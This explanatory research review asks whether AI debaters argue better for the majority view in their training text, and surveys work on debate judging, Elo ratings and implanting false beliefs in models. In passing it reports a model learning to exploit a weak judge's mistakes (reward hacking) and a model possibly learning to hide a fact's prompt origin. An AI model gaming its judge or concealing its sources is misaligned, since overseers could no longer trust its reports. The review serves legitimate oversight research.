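# Do AI Debaters Argue Better for the Majority View in Their Training Text?

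## What does it mean for one side of an AI debate to be stronger?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks where the supervisor cannot check the work directly. In a debate, two language models, programs that learn to write from very large bodies of text, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers use debate both to help a judge decide and to train models by rewarding the debater that wins.

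The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer labelled correct. For a question about a short story, the label comes from the story, but for a contested question in science or medicine, it usually comes from expert consensus, the answer most specialists accept. The debaters may have trained on far more text for that answer than against it. If this makes them argue better for it, part of the measured accuracy comes from that advantage, and the same advantage would make judges more likely to choose the wrong answer when the specialists are mistaken.

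### The debate game and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate. Two agents see a question and each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who won, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed these considerations beforehand but can weigh each one as it comes up. Because each agent looks for the most damaging reply, a short exchange can stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments.

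The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this assumption as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and gave a small demonstration with images of handwritten digits. Two agents each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent chose the six pixels. The liar could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and few disputes in medicine or history offer such reliable evidence.

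The premise also needs opponents of similar ability. Irving and colleagues warned that an agent that is too strong might tell lies its opponent cannot refute, and they suggested using the same model for both roles. The debaters are then equally able, but the model may still have much more to say for one answer than for the other. A strength asymmetry is a difference in how persuasively the same model argues the two sides, beyond what the evidence warrants. A position's truth advantage is the extra persuasiveness it has because it is true, and the 2018 premise concerns only this advantage.

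### Consultancy, turn order and swapped sides

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge for one answer, which is wrong half the time. It was meant as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a rater who cannot tell true answers from plausible ones rewards plausibility. Human debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

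The choice of fiction matters because judges don't start with an opinion about an obscure story, whereas they often do on a contested public question. In 91% of the fiction debates, the judge's prior (how likely the judge thought each answer was before reading any argument) was between 45% and 55%.

A chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant is forced to defend an answer it would not endorse. A harder test compares debate with a judge who answers the question alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues,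 2024) made both comparisons over nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It beat the unaided judge when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and gave mixed results when they could not. Elasky and colleagues, working on code and logic puzzles, found that debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of models, the ones in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

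Turn order can favour one side regardless of the merits. In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's argument having seen only the earlier rounds. In sequential debate, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written, and gets the last word. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that its AI judge strongly favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two formats, but they used questions with labelled answers, while Carro and colleagues mostly used moral dilemmas. The last word may matter more when a question has no answer that can be checked.

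Roles can also be unequal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In preliminary runs the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, until a word limit restored the balance. Debate then kept the judge reliable through training, while a model that trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The word limit worked because the critic's advantage came from length, but it would not remove an advantage that comes from training text.

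Swapping sides is the standard protection against questions where one answer is easier to defend. Each debater argues both answers in turn, and the experimenter averages the results. The experimenter also swaps the order in which the judge sees the two arguments, because this order tends to bias AI judges.

### Win rate and Elo rating

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set out the measures that most later work uses. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. To compare many debaters who have not all met, they borrowed the Elo rating from chess, a single number for persuasive strength. If A has rating E_A and B has rating E_B, then

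P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 100 points above B. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the debates, or about 64%. A gap of 200 points gives about 76%, and no gap gives 50%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Khan and colleagues also rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Models scored higher when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap widened as models became more persuasive overall. In Kenton and colleagues (2024), all five rated debaters also scored higher when arguing for the correct answer, but the gap did not clearly widen as debaters became more persuasive.

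The same split works for any pair of sides. Here, the consensus side is the debater with the consensus answer, and the dissenting side is its opponent. If a model is rated 100 points higher on the consensus side than on the dissenting side, and two copies of it debate, the consensus side wins 64% of the time, so accuracy scored against consensus is 64%. If the copies then swap sides, each wins 64% of its debates from the consensus side and 36% from the dissenting side, for an average of 50%. That average correctly shows that the debaters are equally good, but it completely hides the difference between the sides, which appears only when results are broken down by side. Judge accuracy, which Khan and colleagues measure with copies of one model on both sides, includes the full effect of that difference.

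A side is stronger, in this sense, when the same debater wins more often from it. The definition leaves the cause open.

### Truth, expert consensus, training text and belief

We distinguish between the true answer, the expert consensus, the training-text majority and the model's prior belief, although they are usually the same. The training-text majority is the answer that most of the relevant text in a model's training data supports. The model's prior belief is the answer it gives consistently when asked directly, before any debate. This term describes behaviour and does not require that a model believe things as people do.

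Experimenters can seldom check the truth of a disputed claim independently, so they use expert consensus instead. Jones and Bergen (2024) concede in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, that any working notion of truth is provisional. The majority view in the training text is also hard to pin down, because it can depend on which part of the text one counts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the dispute over islands in the Aegean, where Turkish-language documents may more often support the Turkish position and Greek-language documents the Greek one.

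The cause of stomach ulcers shows how the four can differ. Most ulcers that doctors once blamed on stress and excess acid are caused by a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In the early 1980s, expert consensus and nearly all the written record supported the wrong explanation. By the late 1990s specialists had changed their minds, but decades of older articles and popular advice remained. The text available then might still have contained the stress explanation more often than the bacterial one. A model trained on all of it could still have given either answer, depending on how much weight its training gave to recent or authoritative sources.

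The separation matters for the 2018 premise that the liar is at a disadvantage. Carro and colleagues argue that lying means defending what one believes to be false, whereas most debate experiments count anyone who defends an incorrect answer as the liar. A debater that already believes the wrong answer is not lying when it defends it, and might argue as well as its opponent. The debater with the true answer would then have the liar's supposed disadvantage.

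### Why the consensus side might win

The consensus side may have better evidence, which would be an example of the truth advantage. Specialists often accept an answer because the observations support it, and a debater defending that answer can cite those observations while its opponent has to explain them away.

The side arguing for the majority view may also have more material. Jones and Bergen list breadth of training text as one reason language models can be persuasive, since it supplies little-known facts and ready replies to common objections. They were not comparing the two sides of a debate. But if most of the text on a question supports one answer, it is reasonable to expect that the model was trained on more arguments for that answer, and more polished versions of them, whether or not the answer is true.

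A debater may be more willing to argue the consensus answer. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this may hamper a debater told to defend a wrong answer. It could hedge or concede points that a committed advocate would contest. Carro and colleagues found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. But when six models in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) were told which side of a contested question to argue, they argued either side at full strength, with no measurable trace of their own position. Those questions had no correct answer, so the result may not apply to a claim the model treats as false.

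Finally, the judge may have agreed with one side from the start. Irving and colleagues raised this concern about human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. An AI judge may share the debaters' leanings because it learned from similar text. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how readily models change their positions on controversial issues, found that the five models that answered its full set of issues agreed almost unanimously on 26 of them, about 24%. They often disagreed on the rest, so researchers should check for a shared leaning on each question.

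It is hard to work out a judge's prior beliefs from its decisions. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge showed 84.5% agreement on one stance when it decided the same question repeatedly in simultaneous debates between different pairs of debaters. They attribute much of this agreement to the judge's prior beliefs, but the same pattern would appear if one stance were easier to argue.

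To measure a debate's effect, the judge has to answer the question before the debate as well as after it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used this method with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, and showed no gain from consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4, judging without any instruction about what to believe, went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. Ranked by final accuracy alone, the Claude debates would come out well ahead of the human ones, although only the human judges became more accurate.

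When debates are scored against consensus, the measured accuracy rises if the consensus side has better evidence, more material, a more willing debater or a judge who already agreed with it. Only better evidence makes the debate informative. A consensus side that wins 64% of its debates because the observations favour it gets the same score as one that wins 64% because the judge leaned that way. The other three causes may still point towards the truth, since experts and the written record are often right, but then the judge could have done as well by looking up the expert view, asking the model directly or keeping its original opinion. When the consensus is wrong, the evidence favours the dissenting side, while the other three may still favour the consensus.

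## Does the majority view in the training text become the model's own view?

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in its training text. Suppose that 70% of the passages naming a cause for stomach ulcers blame stress and 30% blame a bacterium. If nothing else in a passage indicates which cause it will name, the best prediction gives stress a probability of 70%. A model that makes this prediction and always writes its most probable answer will write "stress" every time. Because the answer is consistent, it counts as a prior belief in the sense used here.

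Real training is more complicated. Correct statements might be easier to learn than false ones because they are consistent with one another, and some documents may affect a model more than others. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and answer accurately.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour correct answers when wrong ones are equally common in the training text. Krestnikov trained transformers, the standard design for language models, from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x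 to 2x + 11. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

The usual test is to check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This is misleading when the error can take many forms. Suppose a model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and there are ten equally likely errors for each problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

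share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50% however many forms the error takes, so a model that scores higher favours the correct solution.

The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Against random errors, it gave the correct solution a 59.0% share of the probability. The share was 59.4% with training text from a different problem generator. Counting only the one error that appeared in the training text would have given 77.6%, overstating the model's preference for the correct solution (its share above 50%) about threefold. Smaller models scored below 50% in the main experiment, partly because they spread probability over solutions they had never seen. The smallest model still gave about a third of the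 probability to wrong answers when Krestnikov trained it on text with no errors.

The correct solution had no advantage over a single consistent false rule. Its share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. The models did not favor the false rule itself; its solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

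The same contrast appeared in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against one false rule. Krestnikov also tested these models on errors that varied from problem to problem but depended on a digit in the question, so a model could learn to predict them. The correct share fell to 43% to 45%. The models may have shifted towards the errors or become less sure of the arithmetic, and the saved results don't show which. The models still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular error in the training text.

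The outcome seems to depend on whether a model can predict the errors, not on how complicated they are. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models filter out complicated false systems more strongly, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim after measuring the correct solution's share. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at about 48%.

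### When errors outnumber correct answers

On most contested questions, far more text supports one answer than the others. When Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and false solutions in the training text, the models followed the majority if the errors came from one false rule. A 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the training solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Pairwise comparison is fair here because one rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. In both cases, the model preferred the false solution more often than the rule's share of the training solutions, much as the ulcer example would suggest.

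Random errors had a different effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The model gave correct solutions more probability than their frequency would predict. The gap appears to widen as errors become more common, but less so among solutions of equal length, and Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink. Even with four wrong solutions for each correct one, the model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in 76% of pairs. Much of this is because the wrong solutions split the remaining probability.

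A mistaken scientific doctrine is more like the single false rule than like random errors. Textbooks, case histories and advice on diet all once gave the same mistaken explanation of ulcers, so a model could learn to predict the explanation in the next document. If Krestnikov's result applies to such doctrines, training a model to predict text would not favor the truth over the doctrine, and the model would give the doctrine as its answer once the doctrine dominated the text.

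Dissenters may also be at a disadvantage if they disagree with one another. Suppose half the text supports the consensus and the other half is split equally among five rival accounts. The consensus gets a probability of 50% and each rival gets 10%, so the consensus is the model's most probable answer even though half the text rejects it. Krestnikov did not test this case, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the ten errors above. The consensus would have this advantage whether or not it was true.

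Toy mathematics leaves out much of what happens when real theories compete. The false rule for expanding brackets conflicted only with correct solutions to the same kinds of problem. A false medical theory also conflicts with reports of patients who did not respond as it predicts, so a model trained on those reports might fit the true account more easily. One consistent error also did worse than the correct solution in Krestnikov's own experiments. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, the model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no measurements that explain this exception.

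Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. But consistently swapping place names does not create a rival theory with its own evidence. Krestnikov leaves open what happens when bodies of real knowledge compete, and makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

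### Popular errors and political majorities in real text

Early language models repeated popular errors from the web. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it was highly probable given a model's training text. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

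Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected this pattern, because a model that learns its training text better also learns its errors better. The scoring favoured small models somewhat, since answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not avoid the question.

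Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by dropping those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% does not estimate how often models repeat misconceptions in general. They also did not count how many documents made each false claim and how many corrected it. Many web pages correct the myth about knuckles, so the false claim may not have been the majority view.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did count documents, using large random samples of the training text that the developers of three model families had published. A classifier labelled each political document as supporting or opposing eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. For each position they computed the score (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number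 opposing. The score is 1 if every document supports the position and −1 if every document opposes it. They then measured the models' own positions by asking them, in many wordings, whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For OLMo 3, the one family with published data for the later training stages, the correlation was already about 0.9 before developers trained the model to follow instructions. The positions therefore seem to form mostly during pretraining.

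Ceron and colleagues stress that this correlation does not establish a cause. Each correlation also rests on only eight data points, and one of the three base models, Pythia, gave so many invalid answers that its result was not statistically significant. The training texts were also very similar to one another in their political positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match another model's training text almost as well as its own.

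### Which documents count for more

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that some documents affect a model more than others, which a simple count of documents ignores. They fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of text. The text was short biographies of 1,000 invented people, in two conflicting versions. One version might be written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, with five texts for each. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9% of the time. It also favoured newspapers over social media and correct spelling over poor spelling.

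Li and colleagues suspected that models favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers, A and B. For some of the people, they added neutrally styled texts supporting one version or the other. For the rest, the model saw only one text from each group. When the extra texts supported A and B equally, the model showed almost no preference. When nine supported A for every one that supported B, the model favoured A even for people with no extra texts. It had learned which newspapers tended to agree with the majority and favoured them even where there was no majority.

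The same method could undo a model's existing preference. Extra texts that supported newspapers and novels equally removed the preference for newspapers, and a nine-to-one ratio in favour of novels reversed it. Li and colleagues used only invented biographies and did not test pretraining. If the effect holds in pretraining, a new finding in a medical journal could influence the model more than its share of the text would suggest, because journals usually agree with much of the other training text. A correct claim that appears mainly in informal or unconventional sources would have less influence.

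### Adding text to change the answer

The clearest way to test whether training text causes a model's views is to train the model on more text from one side and see whether its answers change. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese text, on real news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese state media or a random sample of Chinese web pages moved the answers in the same direction, but less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news rejected the description and referred to a "people's democracy".

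Waight and colleagues also looked for this material in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used to train models. About 1.6% of its Chinese documents closely matched state-scripted or state-selected articles. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the proportion was between 3% and 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. One source can therefore supply a large part of the text on a subject and look like many independent sources once other websites have copied it.

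Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, usually training a separate model for each. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is 350°F. For each fact, they started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true and used a language model to generate 40,000 documents from it, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

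The resulting models could repeat the facts and also apply them in tasks only indirectly related to them, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The variety of the documents was important for this. Models trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions but were much worse at applying the facts elsewhere.

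Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted beliefs in several ways. They told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, which reduced belief only slightly. They asked the models to find the errors in a passage that relied on the false fact, and the models usually missed the false fact. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it led to. The fine-tuned models generally kept their position and often argued back, using supporting details from the invented world. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) had almost no effect on belief.

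False claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, mostly persisted under such questioning. Training worked better the more probable the original model had found the false answer, and this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Implausible claims also needed more documents. A model's existing beliefs therefore limit what new text can change, and might also make an established scientific error harder to correct.

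These experiments show that training text can cause a belief that survives argument, but not how large a majority it takes. Every synthetic document supported the false fact, and the model was trained on them after all its other training. Slocum and colleagues did not count the documents in the original training text that supported the other side, so it is unknown whether those outnumbered the synthetic ones. They also studied isolated facts, whereas a scientific doctrine consists of many connected claims.

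Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found that this made little difference to belief. Li and colleagues had found that sources mattered, but their model had to choose between conflicting texts. The synthetic documents contained no such conflict, which may be why their sources had so little effect.

### Beliefs set through the prompt

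Slocum and colleagues also tried putting false facts in the prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which takes much less compute than training the model on them. The prompted models applied the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make such beliefs stronger. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, so that the model would learn to treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts left out of the training, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard. The rate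 rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

On questions about a fact's consequences, the tagged facts worked nearly as well as separate fine-tuning for each fact, except for events after the model's original training. They did less well when the user asked whether the model was sure, said that reliable sources disagreed, and then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite. The specially trained model stuck to the fact more often than an ordinary prompted model, but less often than one fine-tuned on the fact. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt narrowed the gap with fine-tuning but did not close it. Because this reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model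 went along with most of the tagged facts but usually cited the prompt as its source.

Slocum and colleagues' push-back test was more demanding than Sutradhar and Roger's, because the opponent gave reasons, as a debater would, while Sutradhar and Roger's simulated user only appealed to authority. In both studies, prompted beliefs were weaker than beliefs implanted through training. For an experiment on how belief affects debaters, a fact implanted through training is therefore a better stand-in for a prior belief than one stated in the prompt.

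## Do models argue better for positions they already hold?

In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. They recorded four models' views on contested questions, then had the models argue both sides. The models were more persuasive when arguing for their own views. This is the most direct test of whether belief affects argument, but the result could have other explanations.

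### How the experiment measured belief

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Of these, 200 came from MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios with two possible actions; 50 from MoCa, a set of dilemmas from cognitive science papers; and 50 from BeRDS, a set of disputed opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military is likely to use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

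The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, taking a side in no more than 50 words. Carro and colleagues treated the model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which no model changed its answer.

They also measured how much each model's answers varied when it answered the same question six times. They used entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses giving each answer and a refusal counts as a third answer. The score is 0 if all six responses match and about 1.10 if they divide evenly three ways. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021. GPT-4o's least stable question scored only 0.45, which means five responses gave one answer and one gave another. One of o3's questions scored 1.01, a split of three, two and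 one, but this was exceptional.

The answers were therefore stable, but the models may not have held them firmly. Carro and colleagues did not check whether the models would keep their answers when someone argued against them, and they describe their measure of belief as relatively weak.

The filter also favoured questions with an easy answer. In one remaining scenario, a personal trainer considers claiming false certifications. In another, a judge considers taking a large bribe to let a defendant go. Few people would consider these open questions, although they have no official answer key.

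In the simultaneous debates, each of the six possible pairs of models debated every question twice, swapping sides the second time. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a weaker model than any of the debaters and read every debate in both orders. This gave 24 verdicts per question and 3,480 in all.

### Ratings with and against belief

The overall Elo ratings, which combine debates for and against each model's belief, were similar in the two formats:

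| Debater | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

Carro and colleagues rated each model as two players, one arguing for its own view and one arguing against it, to isolate the effect of belief. Khan and colleagues had done much the same with correct and incorrect answers. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view.

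Carro and colleagues chart these split ratings and describe them in words, but don't give the numbers. In simultaneous debates, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained substantially from arguing for their beliefs, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost a great deal when they argued against theirs. In sequential debates, the gap between arguing for and against their beliefs was relatively small for o3 and Gemini and much larger for GPT-4o. Claude was almost exactly as persuasive as o3 when both argued for what they believed, but it finished far behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

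Consultants also persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their own view, though here the difference was largest for o3 and smaller for Gemini and GPT-4o.

The significance tests reported with the ratings compare the models with one another. They show that o3 was reliably more persuasive than the other models, but not how precisely the experiment measured the difference in persuasiveness between arguing for a belief and arguing against it.

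Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the original premise of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That conclusion follows only if the debaters won more often because they argued better for their beliefs.

### Could the judge explain the gap?

Swapping sides makes the comparison between two debaters fair, but not the comparison between two answers. Suppose all four models believe that the judge in the scenario should refuse the bribe. In every debate on that question, the debater arguing for its belief then argues for refusal, and the other argues against what it believes. If refusal wins most of the time, the ratings will show an advantage for belief. The debaters may have argued better for refusal because they believed in it, but refusal may also be easier to defend, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may have agreed with it from the start.

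Carro and colleagues do not report how often all four debaters held the same belief, but the debaters probably agreed often. The paper sorts the scenarios into 34 groups by which moral norm the models put first and what it conflicted with. For example, when obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, the models consistently chose the law. This grouping would make little sense if the models had usually disagreed.

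The judge was also very consistent. In simultaneous debates, it gave the same answer in about 20 of the 24 verdicts on each question (84.5%). A judge that tossed a coin would reach about 58%, because one answer usually gets more than half the verdicts by chance.

That much consistency could produce a large gap without any difference in how well the debaters argued. Suppose the four debaters agree on every question, and the judge picks their shared answer 84.5% of the time whatever anyone writes. A debater arguing for its own belief then wins 84.5% of its debates, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 295 points. If the debaters' shared answer is the one the judge favours on only 70% of questions, the win rate is

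0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.638

or about 64%, and the gap is still about 98 points.

The consultancy results indicate the judge's own view better, because the consultants had no opponent. Each of the four models argued for each answer once, so the judge heard four cases for each. A judge that always accepted what it heard would split its verdicts evenly. Instead, an average of 77.7% of the verdicts on a question, or about 6.2 out of 8, favoured the same answer. Only four consultants had argued for that answer, so in at least 2.2 of the other four sessions on average, the judge chose an answer that nobody in the session had defended. Those consultants may have had a weak case, but they didn't lose to a more skilful opponent.

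Other research gives mixed evidence on how firmly models hold their first opinions. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had models from three families discuss ethical questions and news stories in groups. Their final positions stayed close to their initial leanings, even though the discussions lost up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to an issue. But the models in *MillStone* changed their positions on many issues when given arguments, and most of the models found the same arguments persuasive. A judge's first opinion therefore does not settle the verdict, but it could easily explain part of a gap like this one.

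The size of the gap differed between models, which does suggest that the debaters themselves made a difference. If all the debaters shared the same beliefs, and the only causes were the judge's opinion and the merits of each answer, the gap should be about equally large for every model. Weaker debaters did not simply have larger gaps, since o3, the best debater, and Gemini, one of the worst, both had small gaps in sequential debates. GPT-4o may be worse than the others at defending answers it does not believe. But the gaps could also differ because some models disagreed with the judge more often than others, or by chance.

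The prompts may have affected the gap too. For each question, Carro and colleagues invented a judge who would disagree with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. Under the published prompts, the debaters had to convince this person, but the real judge had no such character. Debaters were therefore writing for a sympathetic reader when they argued against their belief and a hostile one when they argued for it. Carro and colleagues ran no full debates without the invented judge, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

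A cleaner test would use questions on which the debaters disagree. If Claude believes one answer and GPT-4o believes another, each can argue for Claude's answer against the same opponent and before the same judge, so that the answer's merits and the judge's opinion are the same in both debates. If Claude then does better than expected from its general skill, and GPT-4o does worse, belief is the likely reason. Carro and colleagues did not report this comparison, and they recorded judges' opinions before the debates only in their 2026 study.

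Even a clear result would not show that training text caused it. Nobody counted how much of the models' training text recommends refusing bribes, and developers also train models directly to be honest and law-abiding. The questions were mostly moral dilemmas, so the results may not apply to scientific disputes, where a debater can cite observations.

### Better arguments on the losing side

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments. For each model and question, they paired one argument from each of the three rounds in which the model had defended its belief with one in which it had argued the opposite. With four models and 145 questions, this made 1,740 pairs for each debate format. They did not tell GPT-5-chat which model had written the arguments or what that model believed. GPT-5-chat judged which argument in each pair was more relevant, which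 was clearer and which had better evidence. It preferred the arguments against the model's belief on all three criteria, and the differences were highly significant.

The arguments models made against their own beliefs were also slightly more aggressive. When GPT-5-chat had to choose the less aggressive argument of a pair, it chose the one against the debater's belief 46% of the time.

If the models argued better for what they believed, we would expect those arguments to get higher ratings. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold takes more effort, which may lead to more elaborate arguments. Their evidence comes from studies of people who lie, and they doubt how well it applies to language models. A simpler explanation may be that a debater can defend refusing a bribe in a sentence or two, while its opponent needs examples and unusual considerations to make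 any case. The opponent's argument could then be richer and still lose because the answer is worse, or because the judge never accepted it.

The ratings do not prove this. GPT-5-chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have different standards, and rating single arguments misses much of what wins a debate, such as answering the other side's strongest point. A clear and relevant argument can also be unconvincing. But the ratings make it harder to attribute the wins to better writing, and GPT-5-chat's own opinions do not easily explain the ratings. If it agreed with the debaters' beliefs, as seems likely for questions about bribes and false certifications, any bias from its opinions should have raised the scores of the arguments it rated lower.

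### When debaters choose their answer

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied the related question of whether a model that already believes an answer can persuade a weaker judge of it even when the answer is wrong. To test this, they introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent argues for the other. They compared it with open consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for the answer it prefers.

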